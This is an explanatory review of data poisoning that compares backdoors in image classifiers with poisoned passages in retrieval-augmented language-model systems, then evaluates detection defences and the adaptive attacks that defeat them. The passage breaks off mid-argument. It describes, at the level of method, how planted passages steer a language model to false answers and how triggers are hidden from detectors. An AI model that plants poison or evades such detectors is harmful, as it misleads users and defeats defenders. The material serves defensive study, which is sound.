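# Why Defences Against Data Poisoning Remain Hard: Image Classifiers Compared with Text Retrieval

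## How training sets and document collections are poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters data so that a machine learning system that trains on it, or reads from it, misbehaves as the attacker wants. The attacker usually has no access to the system's code or the machines that run it, and instead exploits the way developers gather data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, explain that an outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for an automated collector to pick up, or send them directly to a system that accepts contributions, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. For example, Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn language from its users, and Tay learned offensive statements from them.

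In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note that most of the research concerns image classifiers. They sort the attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning makes the model err on particular inputs that the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning installs hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker. Newer research covers the poisoning of document collections from which language models fetch text before they answer. Poisoning works differently in the two cases, which affects the defences that can apply to each.

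### A sticker on a stop sign

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. A training algorithm goes through thousands of pictures, each labelled with its class, and adjusts the numbers inside the network (its weights) until the outputs match the labels. To classify a picture, the network first turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called the picture's representation, and its final step uses that representation to choose the class.

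Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early example of a backdoor in such a network in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, and changed the copy's label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the original and altered pictures together. To fit the false labels, the network had to associate the yellow square with the speed-limit class, and it did so while also learning to classify the unaltered signs.

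The finished network classed 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network that Gu and colleagues trained without poison, so a customer who checked it on ordinary photographs would have seen almost nothing wrong. However, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the class that received the poison, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, the network classed it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

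The attack success rate (ASR), here 90.3%, is the share of backdoored test inputs that yield the attacker's chosen output. The poison rate, ε, is the share of the data that the attacker controls. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a bright mark in the corner of the image, Gu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded with only 10% of the training images doctored. Raising ε made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on unaltered digits, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to keep ε low.

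Gu and colleagues also examined the neurons inside the traffic-sign networks. In the last layer that extracts visual features, they found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. Several defences similarly assume that poisoned examples look different from honest ones in the network's representations, even when the pictures themselves look harmless.

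The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the planted pictures have wrong labels, and a person looking through them would see stop signs labelled as speed limits. In a clean-label attack, every planted example keeps a correct label, so the labels don't reveal the attack. Cinà and colleagues explain that attackers use this method when experts or automatic procedures check the labels, and that they change the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. Goldblum and colleagues describe one variety in which the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a correctly labelled picture until its representation is close to that of another picture, the target. A classifier trained on enough of these pictures misclassifies the target. This variety needs no trigger, since the attacker never alters the target.

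In the BadNets experiment, the user outsourced training to the attacker, who had full control of the training procedure. Cinà and colleagues distinguish this setting from one in which the user runs the training and only the data comes from outside. A user who outsources training never learns which training set was used and can examine only the finished model. This rules out defences that search the training set for poison, because they require access to the data.

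### Passages planted in a document collection

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which ends at some date and leaves gaps in specialist fields. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets the model consult documents. A RAG system consists of a collection of texts (such as Wikipedia, news articles or a company's internal files), a retriever, and the language model.

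The collection is cut into passages, and an encoder turns each passage *T* into a vector, its embedding *g(T)*, with passages of similar meaning receiving similar vectors. When a user asks a question *Q*, a second encoder, sometimes the same one, turns the question into a vector *f(Q)*. The retriever then scores every passage by the similarity of the two vectors,

score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f(Q)*, *g(T)*),

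where Sim is usually the dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. It hands the *k* highest-scoring passages, the top-k, to the language model together with the question. The model writes its answer from them.

Anyone who can add text to the collection can influence the answers without any training. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) show how. The attacker picks a target question and a false target answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and inserts a few passages into the collection. Each passage must rank in the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), or it has no effect. It must also lead the language model to produce the target answer when given as context (the generation condition).

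In the main experiment, the attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the language model. The collection held 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions benchmark. Zou and colleagues inserted five passages for each of 100 target questions, working through the questions ten at a time. The retriever fetched the top five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 answered. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97%, counting an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. The ASR was 99% on a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91% on one of 8.8 million.

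Five poisoned passages in a collection of 2.7 million is a poison rate of about two in a million per question. But on average, 96% of the top five passages retrieved for the language model were the attacker's. Anyone reporting a poison rate for a retrieval system therefore needs to say whether it was measured in the collection or in the context that reaches the model.

Zou and colleagues showed that both conditions are necessary by running attacks that met only one of them. Planted text that merely repeated the target question always reached the top five but produced the target answer in only 3% of cases. Text optimised only to steer the language model never reached the top five and succeeded in 2%. False but fluent passages with no part written for the retriever succeeded in 69%, since many were relevant enough for the retriever to fetch anyway.

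The 97% success rate depends on the experimental set-up, and it was measured on PaLM 2, which is no longer available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and measured 62%; across ten newer models, the rate ranged from 54% to 76%. The rate fell to 3% when they added many more passages with the correct answer to the collection. Later attacks need only one poisoned passage per question, as in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five such attacks on eight language models and reports that success depends strongly on the model.

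The ASR also depends on how successes are counted. When Zou and colleagues checked their automatic count by reading the answers themselves, the ASR for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much larger gap when they planted only one passage per question. On 100 questions, without any defence, the target answer appeared in 60 outputs, but a second language model acting as judge classed only 35 as endorsing it and nine as uncertain. Text matching counts an answer as a success for the attacker even when it mentions the false claim only to reject it. The two counts may differ more here because only one of the five passages is planted, so the model usually has honest passages to compare with it.

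### How to score a detector

Many defences are detectors. They give each picture or passage a suspicion score, and the defender discards everything above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of poisoned items that it doesn't. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of clean items that it flags.

Suppose a detector gives five clean passages scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and two poisoned passages scores of 0.5 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.45, it discards both poisoned passages and the clean one scored 0.6, so the true-positive rate is 100% and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. With a threshold of 0.65, it keeps all the clean passages but discards only one of the two poisoned ones. The detector's operating point is the threshold the defender uses, together with the resulting miss rate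 and FPR.

AUROC measures the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what random scoring would give. The two poisoned and five honest passages form ten such pairs. The poisoned passage at 0.7 outscores all five honest ones and the one at 0.5 outscores four, so the AUROC is nine out of ten, or 0.9. If the defender set the threshold at 0.8, the detector would catch neither poisoned passage, though the AUROC would still be 0.9.

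This happens with real detectors. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, trained a detector for poisoned medical passages and then padded the poison with shuffled words until it was as long as the honest text. The AUROC was 0.953, which looks excellent, while at the threshold in use the detector missed 98.6% of the poison. A threshold chosen to give an FPR of 5% would have missed 32.1%. (Passages made by the PoisonedRAG recipe have a peculiarity of their own, in that they open with the target question, and Kumar and Sahaym argue that this has flattered many published detectors.)

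The harm from a given false positive rate (FPR) depends on how many items the detector examines. At an FPR of 1%, a detector that screened the whole Natural Questions collection would discard about 26,800 clean passages to find a handful of planted ones. If it screened only five clean passages retrieved for each question, it would remove about one passage every twenty questions.

### The two cases side by side

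To attack an image classifier, the attacker must insert the poison before training, and somebody must later show the trigger to the trained model, as with the note on the stop sign. Targeted poisoning without a trigger doesn't need the second step. The PoisonedRAG attacker does not alter the user's question and only has to guess what people will ask. In Kumar and Sahaym's threat model for a retrieval system, the attacker controls the text of documents in sources it owns or has broken into. The defender controls everything else, including the record of which source each document came from.

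The two systems also need different repairs once poisoning is discovered. An image classifier's backdoor is in its weights, so deleting the poisoned pictures does not repair a model already trained on them. The defender can train again on clean data or try to repair the model, but partial retraining may not be enough. Gu and colleagues took a US traffic-sign network with a backdoor that made it misclassify signs carrying a trigger, and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the original trigger. A network that had never had a backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% with the same trigger. In a retrieval system, the planted text remains a separate item in the collection, so a defender who finds it can delete it to keep it out of later answers, without changing the language model's weights.

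| | Image classifier, poisoned training set | RAG system, poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A share ε of the training pictures and sometimes their labels; for a backdoor, also the trigger in later inputs | The text of a few inserted passages, but not the language model or the user's question |
| When the harm begins | After a training run that includes the poison, when the trigger or the target picture comes up | As soon as the passage is in the collection and somebody asks the target question |
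| Whether labels exist | Yes; wrong in a dirty-label attack, correct in a clean-label attack | No; a passage can be true or false, but it has no class label to check |
| What the defender can inspect | Pictures, labels and the trained model's representations; only the finished model if someone else did the training | Passages, their embeddings and their sources; at question time also the question, the top-k and the answer |
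| How to undo a discovered attack | Remove the poison and retrain, or repair the weights | Delete the planted passages |

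## The view that poison leaves a detectable mark: spectral signatures and activation clustering

Two defences published in 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poison in a network's representations instead of in the pictures. With either method, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples, and then examines how the network represents that data. The original tests of these methods and their first refinements date from 2018 to 2021 and used the attacks of that time, so they are a better guide to how the methods work than to how well the methods would perform today.

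### Why a trigger should show up in the representations

The poisoned stop signs in the BadNets attack still had everything that makes a stop sign recognisable, so the network could fit the false label only if the yellow square outweighed the rest of the sign. Since the network computes the class from the representation, the square had to change the representation substantially. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training encourages the network to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the false label and amplifying the trigger helps the network fit the training data. The more the network amplifies it, the further the poisoned pictures move from the clean pictures with the same label.

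Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reach the same expectation by slightly different reasoning. The network puts a clean speed-limit sign in the speed-limit class because it has the features of a speed-limit sign, but puts a poisoned stop sign there because it has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. A successfully backdoored network can also still tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs. The poisoned pictures should therefore stay fairly close to the stop signs they came from and away from the genuine speed-limit signs.

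Later experiments support the idea that the trigger dominates. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted 200 pictures carrying the trigger, about 0.5% of the data, in a set of German traffic signs. Although all 200 came from a single class, the trigger sent 54.6% of pictures from across all the classes to the attacker's chosen class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, 98.7% went to the chosen class.

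If this account is right, an attacker has a hard problem, because the mark comes from training, which the user does in these studies. Tran and colleagues argue that an undetectable attack would have to ensure that training never produces such a signature. Chen and colleagues add that the attacker would need poisoned pictures whose representations resemble those of the target class under whatever architecture and settings the user picks. They saw no obvious way round their defence but called for more work on the question, and later attacks reduced the separation between poisoned and clean representations.

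### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures is a method for finding a small, distant group within a class. It has six steps.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take all the pictures with one label, collect the representation *R(xᵢ)* of each, and subtract their mean *R̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which these centred representations vary most. (In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector.)
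4. Give each picture the score τᵢ = ((*R(xᵢ)* − *R̄*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures that the defender thinks the class could contain.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class, each marked with a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. They give the poison rate ε as 5% or 10% because they measured it against that one class. 250 pictures are about 0.5% of the whole training set.

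Their full results cover 18 backdoors at both rates. The method removed every poisoned picture in 20 of the 36 runs. In the worst run, it missed 57 of the 250, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. For comparison, a network trained on clean data misclassifies 1.2% of the same marked pictures into the backdoor's target class. In every run, the retrained network's rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 92% to 93%.

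The procedure needed the learned representation to work. When Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Simpler statistics computed on the representations, such as their lengths or their projections onto a random direction, didn't separate the two groups well either.

The method also discards many clean pictures. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned pictures per class, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, and at most 250 of those are poisoned. That is a false-positive rate (FPR) of at least 7%. On CIFAR-10, losing these pictures did no visible harm to accuracy, but it might matter more in a dataset with few examples per class.

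Two of the four reviewers of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) asked, in reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS, what would happen if a clean class contained natural subgroups. In a class of mammals made up of bears, dogs and cats, for example, a method that looks for a second group could pick out the bears. In the paper's one test of this kind, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and planted marked cars in it. The method removed all the poison in all eight runs. One reviewer was still unpersuaded after Tran and colleagues replied, and wanted tests on classes with sharply distinct subgroups. The same reviewer objected that nobody had tested the method against an attacker who knew about it.

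### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the method is certain to separate the groups. Among the representations with one label, suppose that a share 1 − ε are clean, with mean μ₁, and a share ε are poisoned, with mean μ₂. Let σ² be a number that the variance of neither group exceeds in any direction. If

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a threshold on the score that catches all but a share ε of the poisoned pictures and flags less than a share ε of the clean ones.

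If σ = 1 and ε = 5%, the right-hand side is 6/0.05 = 120, so the two means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At ε = 0.5%, it is 1,200, and the distance rises to about 35. These figures assume unlimited data. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10, which raises the distances to about 14 and 45.

Rare poison has to lie further from the clean pictures to be detected, because it adds less to the variance of the class. A poisoned group at distance *d* from the clean one adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance along the line between the two means. At ε = 5% and a distance of 11, that is about 5.7. The clean pictures have a variance of at most 1 in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance must point roughly towards the poison. At ε = 0.5% and the same distance, the poison adds only 0.6. An ordinary difference between clean pictures, perhaps in their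 backgrounds, may add more variance than that, and the method would then score the pictures by that difference.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants "somewhat arbitrary". Their proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data and is therefore conservative. To guarantee that no more than 5% of clean pictures fall beyond a threshold, it requires a threshold about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas 2 would be enough for normally distributed data.

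Measurements by Tran and colleagues suggest that the method can work even when the condition is far from met. When they planted marked pictures of planes among the birds, the mean representation of the class moved by 6.2. If they planted 500 pictures in that run, the planes made up one-eleventh of the class, and their mean was about 68 away from the birds' mean. The singular values they list imply a standard deviation of about 17 for the birds in their most variable direction. The two means would then be about four standard deviations apart, half of what the condition requires at that poison rate. Yet whenever they planted 500 pictures among the birds, the method removed at least 493 of them.

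Needing an upper bound on ε is a more awkward limitation in practice, because only the attacker knows the true value. Setting the bound too low leaves poison in the training set, and setting it too high discards more clean data.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues divide each class into two groups and check whether one of them is poison. As with spectral signatures, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and runs every training example through it. The defender keeps the activations of the last hidden layer as the representation and sorts them by class.

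Chen and colleagues next shortened these long lists of numbers to ten per example, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. They used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. Then they applied *k*-means clustering with *k* = 2. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

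Since *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- Relative size. A clean class tends to split into halves of similar size. A class with 10% poison tends to split into one cluster with about 10% of the examples and another with the rest.
- Silhouette score. This measures how much closer the points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well, which suggests poison.
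- Reclassification. The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples should mostly receive their given label. Poisoned ones should mostly go to the class they came from, because the new network has never learned the trigger.

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 10% of each class poisoned, it separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, and the results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels at 10% was only 58.6% accurate. On US traffic signs poisoned as in BadNets, accuracy was 100% with either 15% or 33% of the class poisoned.

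Chen and colleagues also tested activation clustering on text, using a small neural network that sorts Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into positive and negative. They added a made-up signature to the end of some positive reviews and labelled those reviews negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the method again separated the poisoned reviews from the rest with 100% accuracy, producing clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. When they extracted the main topics of each cluster, the smaller one was full of words such as "good", "fun" and "funny", which are unexpected in reviews labelled negative, along with the signature.

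So the approach can work on text as well as images. But the film-review classifier resembles an image classifier in the relevant ways, with fixed classes, labelled examples and a hidden layer trained on those labels. The trigger was also an easy one, a fixed string that appears nowhere else in the data. The experiment covers one dataset and one trigger, and Chen and colleagues describe it as an initial exploration.

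They found reclassification the most reliable way to judge the clusters. For each excluded cluster, they divided the number of examples that the new network gave their original label by the number it gave to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored 3.5 or more, so a threshold of 1 separated them easily. The other two tests made mistakes. A class of assorted warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. Some clean digit classes split 30 to 70, almost exactly as the warning signs did when 30% of them were poisoned. However, reclassification requires training another network, which the other two tests don't.

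Natural subgroups caused little trouble in these experiments. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted 4s, 5s and 6s in it, and accuracy was still 99.9%. They suggest that the network had to learn to tell a 6 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8, because 7s and 8s had the same label.

The poison rates were high, though. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not install a working backdoor with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so their results there start at 15%. They offer no evidence about attacks that work with 1% or 2%.

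Activation clustering also led to a repair that needs less training than starting again without the poison. The defender gives the poisoned examples their correct labels and continues training the existing model. On MNIST, with a third of the data poisoned, this took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. The error rate on clean and poisoned digits together fell from about a third to under 2% in every class that Chen and colleagues list.

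### SPECTRE: finding a weaker mark

Both methods work less well when the attacker plants fewer poisoned images. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the uneven spread of the clean data. Clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the poison often differs from them in a direction where they vary little, so a search for the greatest variance misses it.

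Suppose the clean pictures have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 2.5% of the class is poison lying 6 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1.9, but the variance in the first is 100. Spectral signatures would therefore score every picture along the first direction, where poisoned and clean pictures look alike. If the defender whitens the data, rescaling it so that the clean pictures have a variance of 1 in both directions, the poison makes the total variance larger in the second direction, at about 1.9 compared with 1 in the first, and so stands out.

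To whiten the data, the defender has to know how the clean pictures vary, but has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. SPECTRE uses robust estimation, which recovers the mean and covariance of the clean data even when a share ε of the sample is corrupt. These methods have a guarantee for normally distributed data, but need on the order of *d*²/ε² examples, where *d* is the length of the representation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, *d* was 4,096 and each class had only 5,000 pictures. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the representations onto a much smaller number of directions. No fixed number worked for every attack, so they try many and keep the one that makes the suspected poison stand out most.

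SPECTRE also changed the score. After whitening, a defender could score each picture by its total distance from the mean, which treats all directions alike, or by its distance along the single most variable direction. Each choice failed on some attacks. On one attack with 500 planted pictures, the total distance left three of them in the data and the single direction left 118. On another with about 62, the total distance left 22 and the single direction left five. SPECTRE's "quantum entropy" score is a compromise that uses every direction but gives more weight to those with unusually high variance. It left no planted pictures in the first case and five in the second. As in the original method, the defender then removes 1.5ε of the class and retrains.

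Hayase and colleagues compared the three defences on CIFAR-10, mostly with trucks mislabelled as deer. They simplified activation clustering but gave it an advantage by identifying the cluster that contained more poison. The table shows how many poisoned pictures each defence removed. In the three-part attack, each planted picture carries one of three marks, which spreads the signal over several directions. The clean-label pictures are genuine deer, slightly altered and marked.

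| Attack | Planted | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three-part pixel | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three-part pixel | 125 | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

With 250 pictures poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 88.0% after spectral signatures and retraining, but 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125, spectral signatures removed only clean deer, so the poison became a larger share of the class and the ASR rose from 62.7% to 83.4%.

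Hayase and colleagues built their network to match the one Tran and colleagues used, but spectral signatures worked much less well in their tests. Across nine further pairs of classes, each with 500 planted pictures with a one-pixel trigger, the method removed between 195 and 491 of them. In Tran and colleagues' tests, it never removed fewer than 493 of 500. The method's success seems to depend heavily on details such as the classes and the trigger.

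SPECTRE also fails in some cases. When Hayase and colleagues planted 125 dog pictures among the cat pictures using the three-part trigger, SPECTRE removed only one of them. The backdoor then succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% with no defence. They suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned pictures at an earlier layer than the one they examined. SPECTRE also needs a value for ε, although they report that the exact number of pictures removed matters little.

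### SCAn: comparing one class with the others

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE's detector all look for two groups within a single class. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn, which uses the other classes to estimate what a single clean group should look like. They designed it for a harder attack, in which the trigger works only on pictures from a particular class and the poisoned and clean representations overlap.

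SCAn treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all members of the class share, and a variation. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose, expression and lighting. The method assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class, since anybody can smile or turn their head. A poisoned class does not fit this model because it contains two identities.

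The defender first estimates the normal variation from a small set of clean pictures. For each class in the training set, the defender then fits two descriptions, one with a single identity and one with two, and calculates how much better the second fits:

*J* = 2 log [P(data | two identities) / P(data | one identity)].

Two identities always fit at least a little better than one, so the size of *J* means little by itself. SCAn therefore compares each class's *J* with the median across classes and flags any class more than about 7.4 standard deviations away. It estimates the standard deviation in a way that a few extreme classes can't distort. Because it compares classes with the median, it works only while most classes are clean.

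Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 poisoned traffic-sign networks for each type of attack, using 1,000 clean pictures to estimate the variation. Against ordinary backdoors, with thresholds set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, SCAn and activation clustering both wrongly flagged 0% of clean classes. Against the class-specific attack, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21.1% and 0%.

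Unlike the earlier methods, SCAn requires some trusted data, though not much. It still worked when the clean set was 0.3% the size of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers aimed at different classes. Tang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the trigger to lower SCAn's score. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen. This is some evidence of robustness, but they were testing their own defence and tried only one search method. They evaluated SCAn only on images and left other kinds of data to future work.

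*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested both refinements against a backdoor planted during *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic pictures. SPECTRE separated the poisoned pictures well on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but failed to separate them on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another set of everyday objects. SCAn did not reliably identify the class the attacker had targeted.

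## The view that the mark comes from weak attacks

In most tests of spectral signatures and activation clustering, the attacker made no effort to keep the poisoned pictures close to the clean ones in the network's representations. The separation between poisoned and clean pictures might be a property of backdoors in general, or only of attacks not designed to avoid it. Critics of the two defences have offered an experiment, an argument about what a backdoor is, and a proof from cryptography. The proof has the strongest conclusion, but it concerns an attacker who trains the model.

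### An attacker who suppresses the mark

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, first confirmed the older finding. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with six known attacks and plotted how the network represented pictures labelled with the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the network to assign to any picture containing the trigger. The poisoned and clean pictures formed separate groups in all six cases, with silhouette scores above 0.25. Three other attacks with more elaborate triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole picture, also produced separate groups.

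There are two possible explanations for the mark. Tran and colleagues suggest that the network learns too strong a signal for the trigger. The other explanation is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut, a rule unrelated to its main task, and so has no reason to represent poisoned and clean pictures alike. Both explanations assume that the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. An attacker who controls some of the training data can make this false. The network then has to use the picture's ordinary content as well as the trigger to fit its training data, so its representations of poisoned pictures combine the two and are closer to those of clean pictures. Most earlier attempts to hide the mark required control of the training procedure, but here the attacker changes only the data and the user trains the network from scratch.

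Qi and colleagues built two such adaptive attacks, one triggered by small patches and the other by a faint image laid over the whole picture. They tested both on CIFAR-10, alongside older attacks with similar triggers. Each attack had 150 planted pictures in the target class. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of planted pictures that the defence removed, and the second is the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining on the remaining data.

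| Defence | Ordinary patch | Adaptive patch | Ordinary overlay | Adaptive overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 97.5% | – / 89.0% | – / 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 76.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 0% / 94.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% |

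SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six older attacks and almost none in the two new ones. The other three defences already did poorly against the ordinary overlay, which nobody had designed to defeat them. The comparison favoured the defences, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random flips and crops of the pictures and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

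Planting fewer pictures would not have been enough to get past SPECTRE. When the ordinary overlay attack used only 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and the ASR fell from 69.7% to 8.7%. Suppressing the mark also makes the attack less effective. The adaptive overlay worked on 76.5% of triggered pictures, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version, and the variant with the strongest suppression worked on 56.5%.

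The results also give defenders some grounds for hope. With about 1,000 planted pictures, the network learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway, and the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. Spectral signatures did better on other set-ups too. On German traffic signs, it removed 74.4% of the adaptive patch poison and 43.0% of the adaptive overlay poison, though it also discarded 25.4% and 17.9% of the clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a different network design, it removed more than half of the poison in both attacks, while the other three defences removed none. (SPECTRE did badly on the traffic signs for other reasons, as it also missed all the poison in three of the four older attacks.)

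Moreover, the mark did not disappear completely. Qi and colleagues knew which pictures were poisoned, so they could look for the flat boundary that best separated them from the clean ones. The two groups still differed, though much less than before. A defender can't draw this boundary without already knowing which pictures are poisoned, but a better detector could still find the remaining difference. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only data could remove it entirely.

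### Backdoors that look like natural features

Qi and colleagues' experiment counts against defences that rely on separation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader argument about any method that searches a training set for poison. Mądry, who had helped to devise spectral signatures, is a co-author.

1. A network learns whichever features help it predict the labels, and a trigger is one of these features.
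2. Honest datasets contain features that work in the same way. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class called "tennis ball", and an attacker can get a picture of something else classed as a tennis ball by adding a small one to it. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other pictures makes the network more likely to answer "deer". Nobody planted either feature.
3. An attacker can use an ordinary object as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network's answers towards "cat".
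4. People who like to photograph their cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset honestly. A detector that has only the dataset to go on will return the same result in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.
5. A detector therefore needs some assumption about what honest data look like or what attacks look like.

Spectral signatures and related defences borrow from robust statistics, where assumptions about the clean data are explicit, for example that the data are close to normally distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so defences for image classifiers rely on other assumptions, often unstated.

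Khaddaj and colleagues list several assumptions that defences make, each of which fails for some attacks or datasets. Some defences assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representations, but this fails against adaptive attacks. Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, but a trigger such as a hat need not be either. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, which is false for some clean-label attacks. Certified defences, which come with a proof that a limited number of planted examples can't change the output, need a classifier that does well using only features found in many training pictures. In real datasets, accuracy also depends on rare features, so these defences can stay accurate only if they certify against a small number of planted examples.

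This argument is persuasive about detectors that make no assumptions, but it doesn't show that the usual assumptions are often wrong. Most attackers may well use triggers that look nothing like natural features. Defenders also tend to have information beyond the dataset itself, such as where each picture came from or a small set of trusted pictures of the kind SCAn uses. An alarm about tennis balls would not be entirely false either, since an attacker can exploit that feature whether or not anybody planted it.

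Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the network's average output on pictures with a feature, after training on exactly *k* other pictures that have it. (The output here is the margin by which the network favours the picture's given label.) The feature's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

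the difference made by one more example. Adding a photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves the network's output on that breed, whereas another photograph with some sky in it changes little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of pictures.

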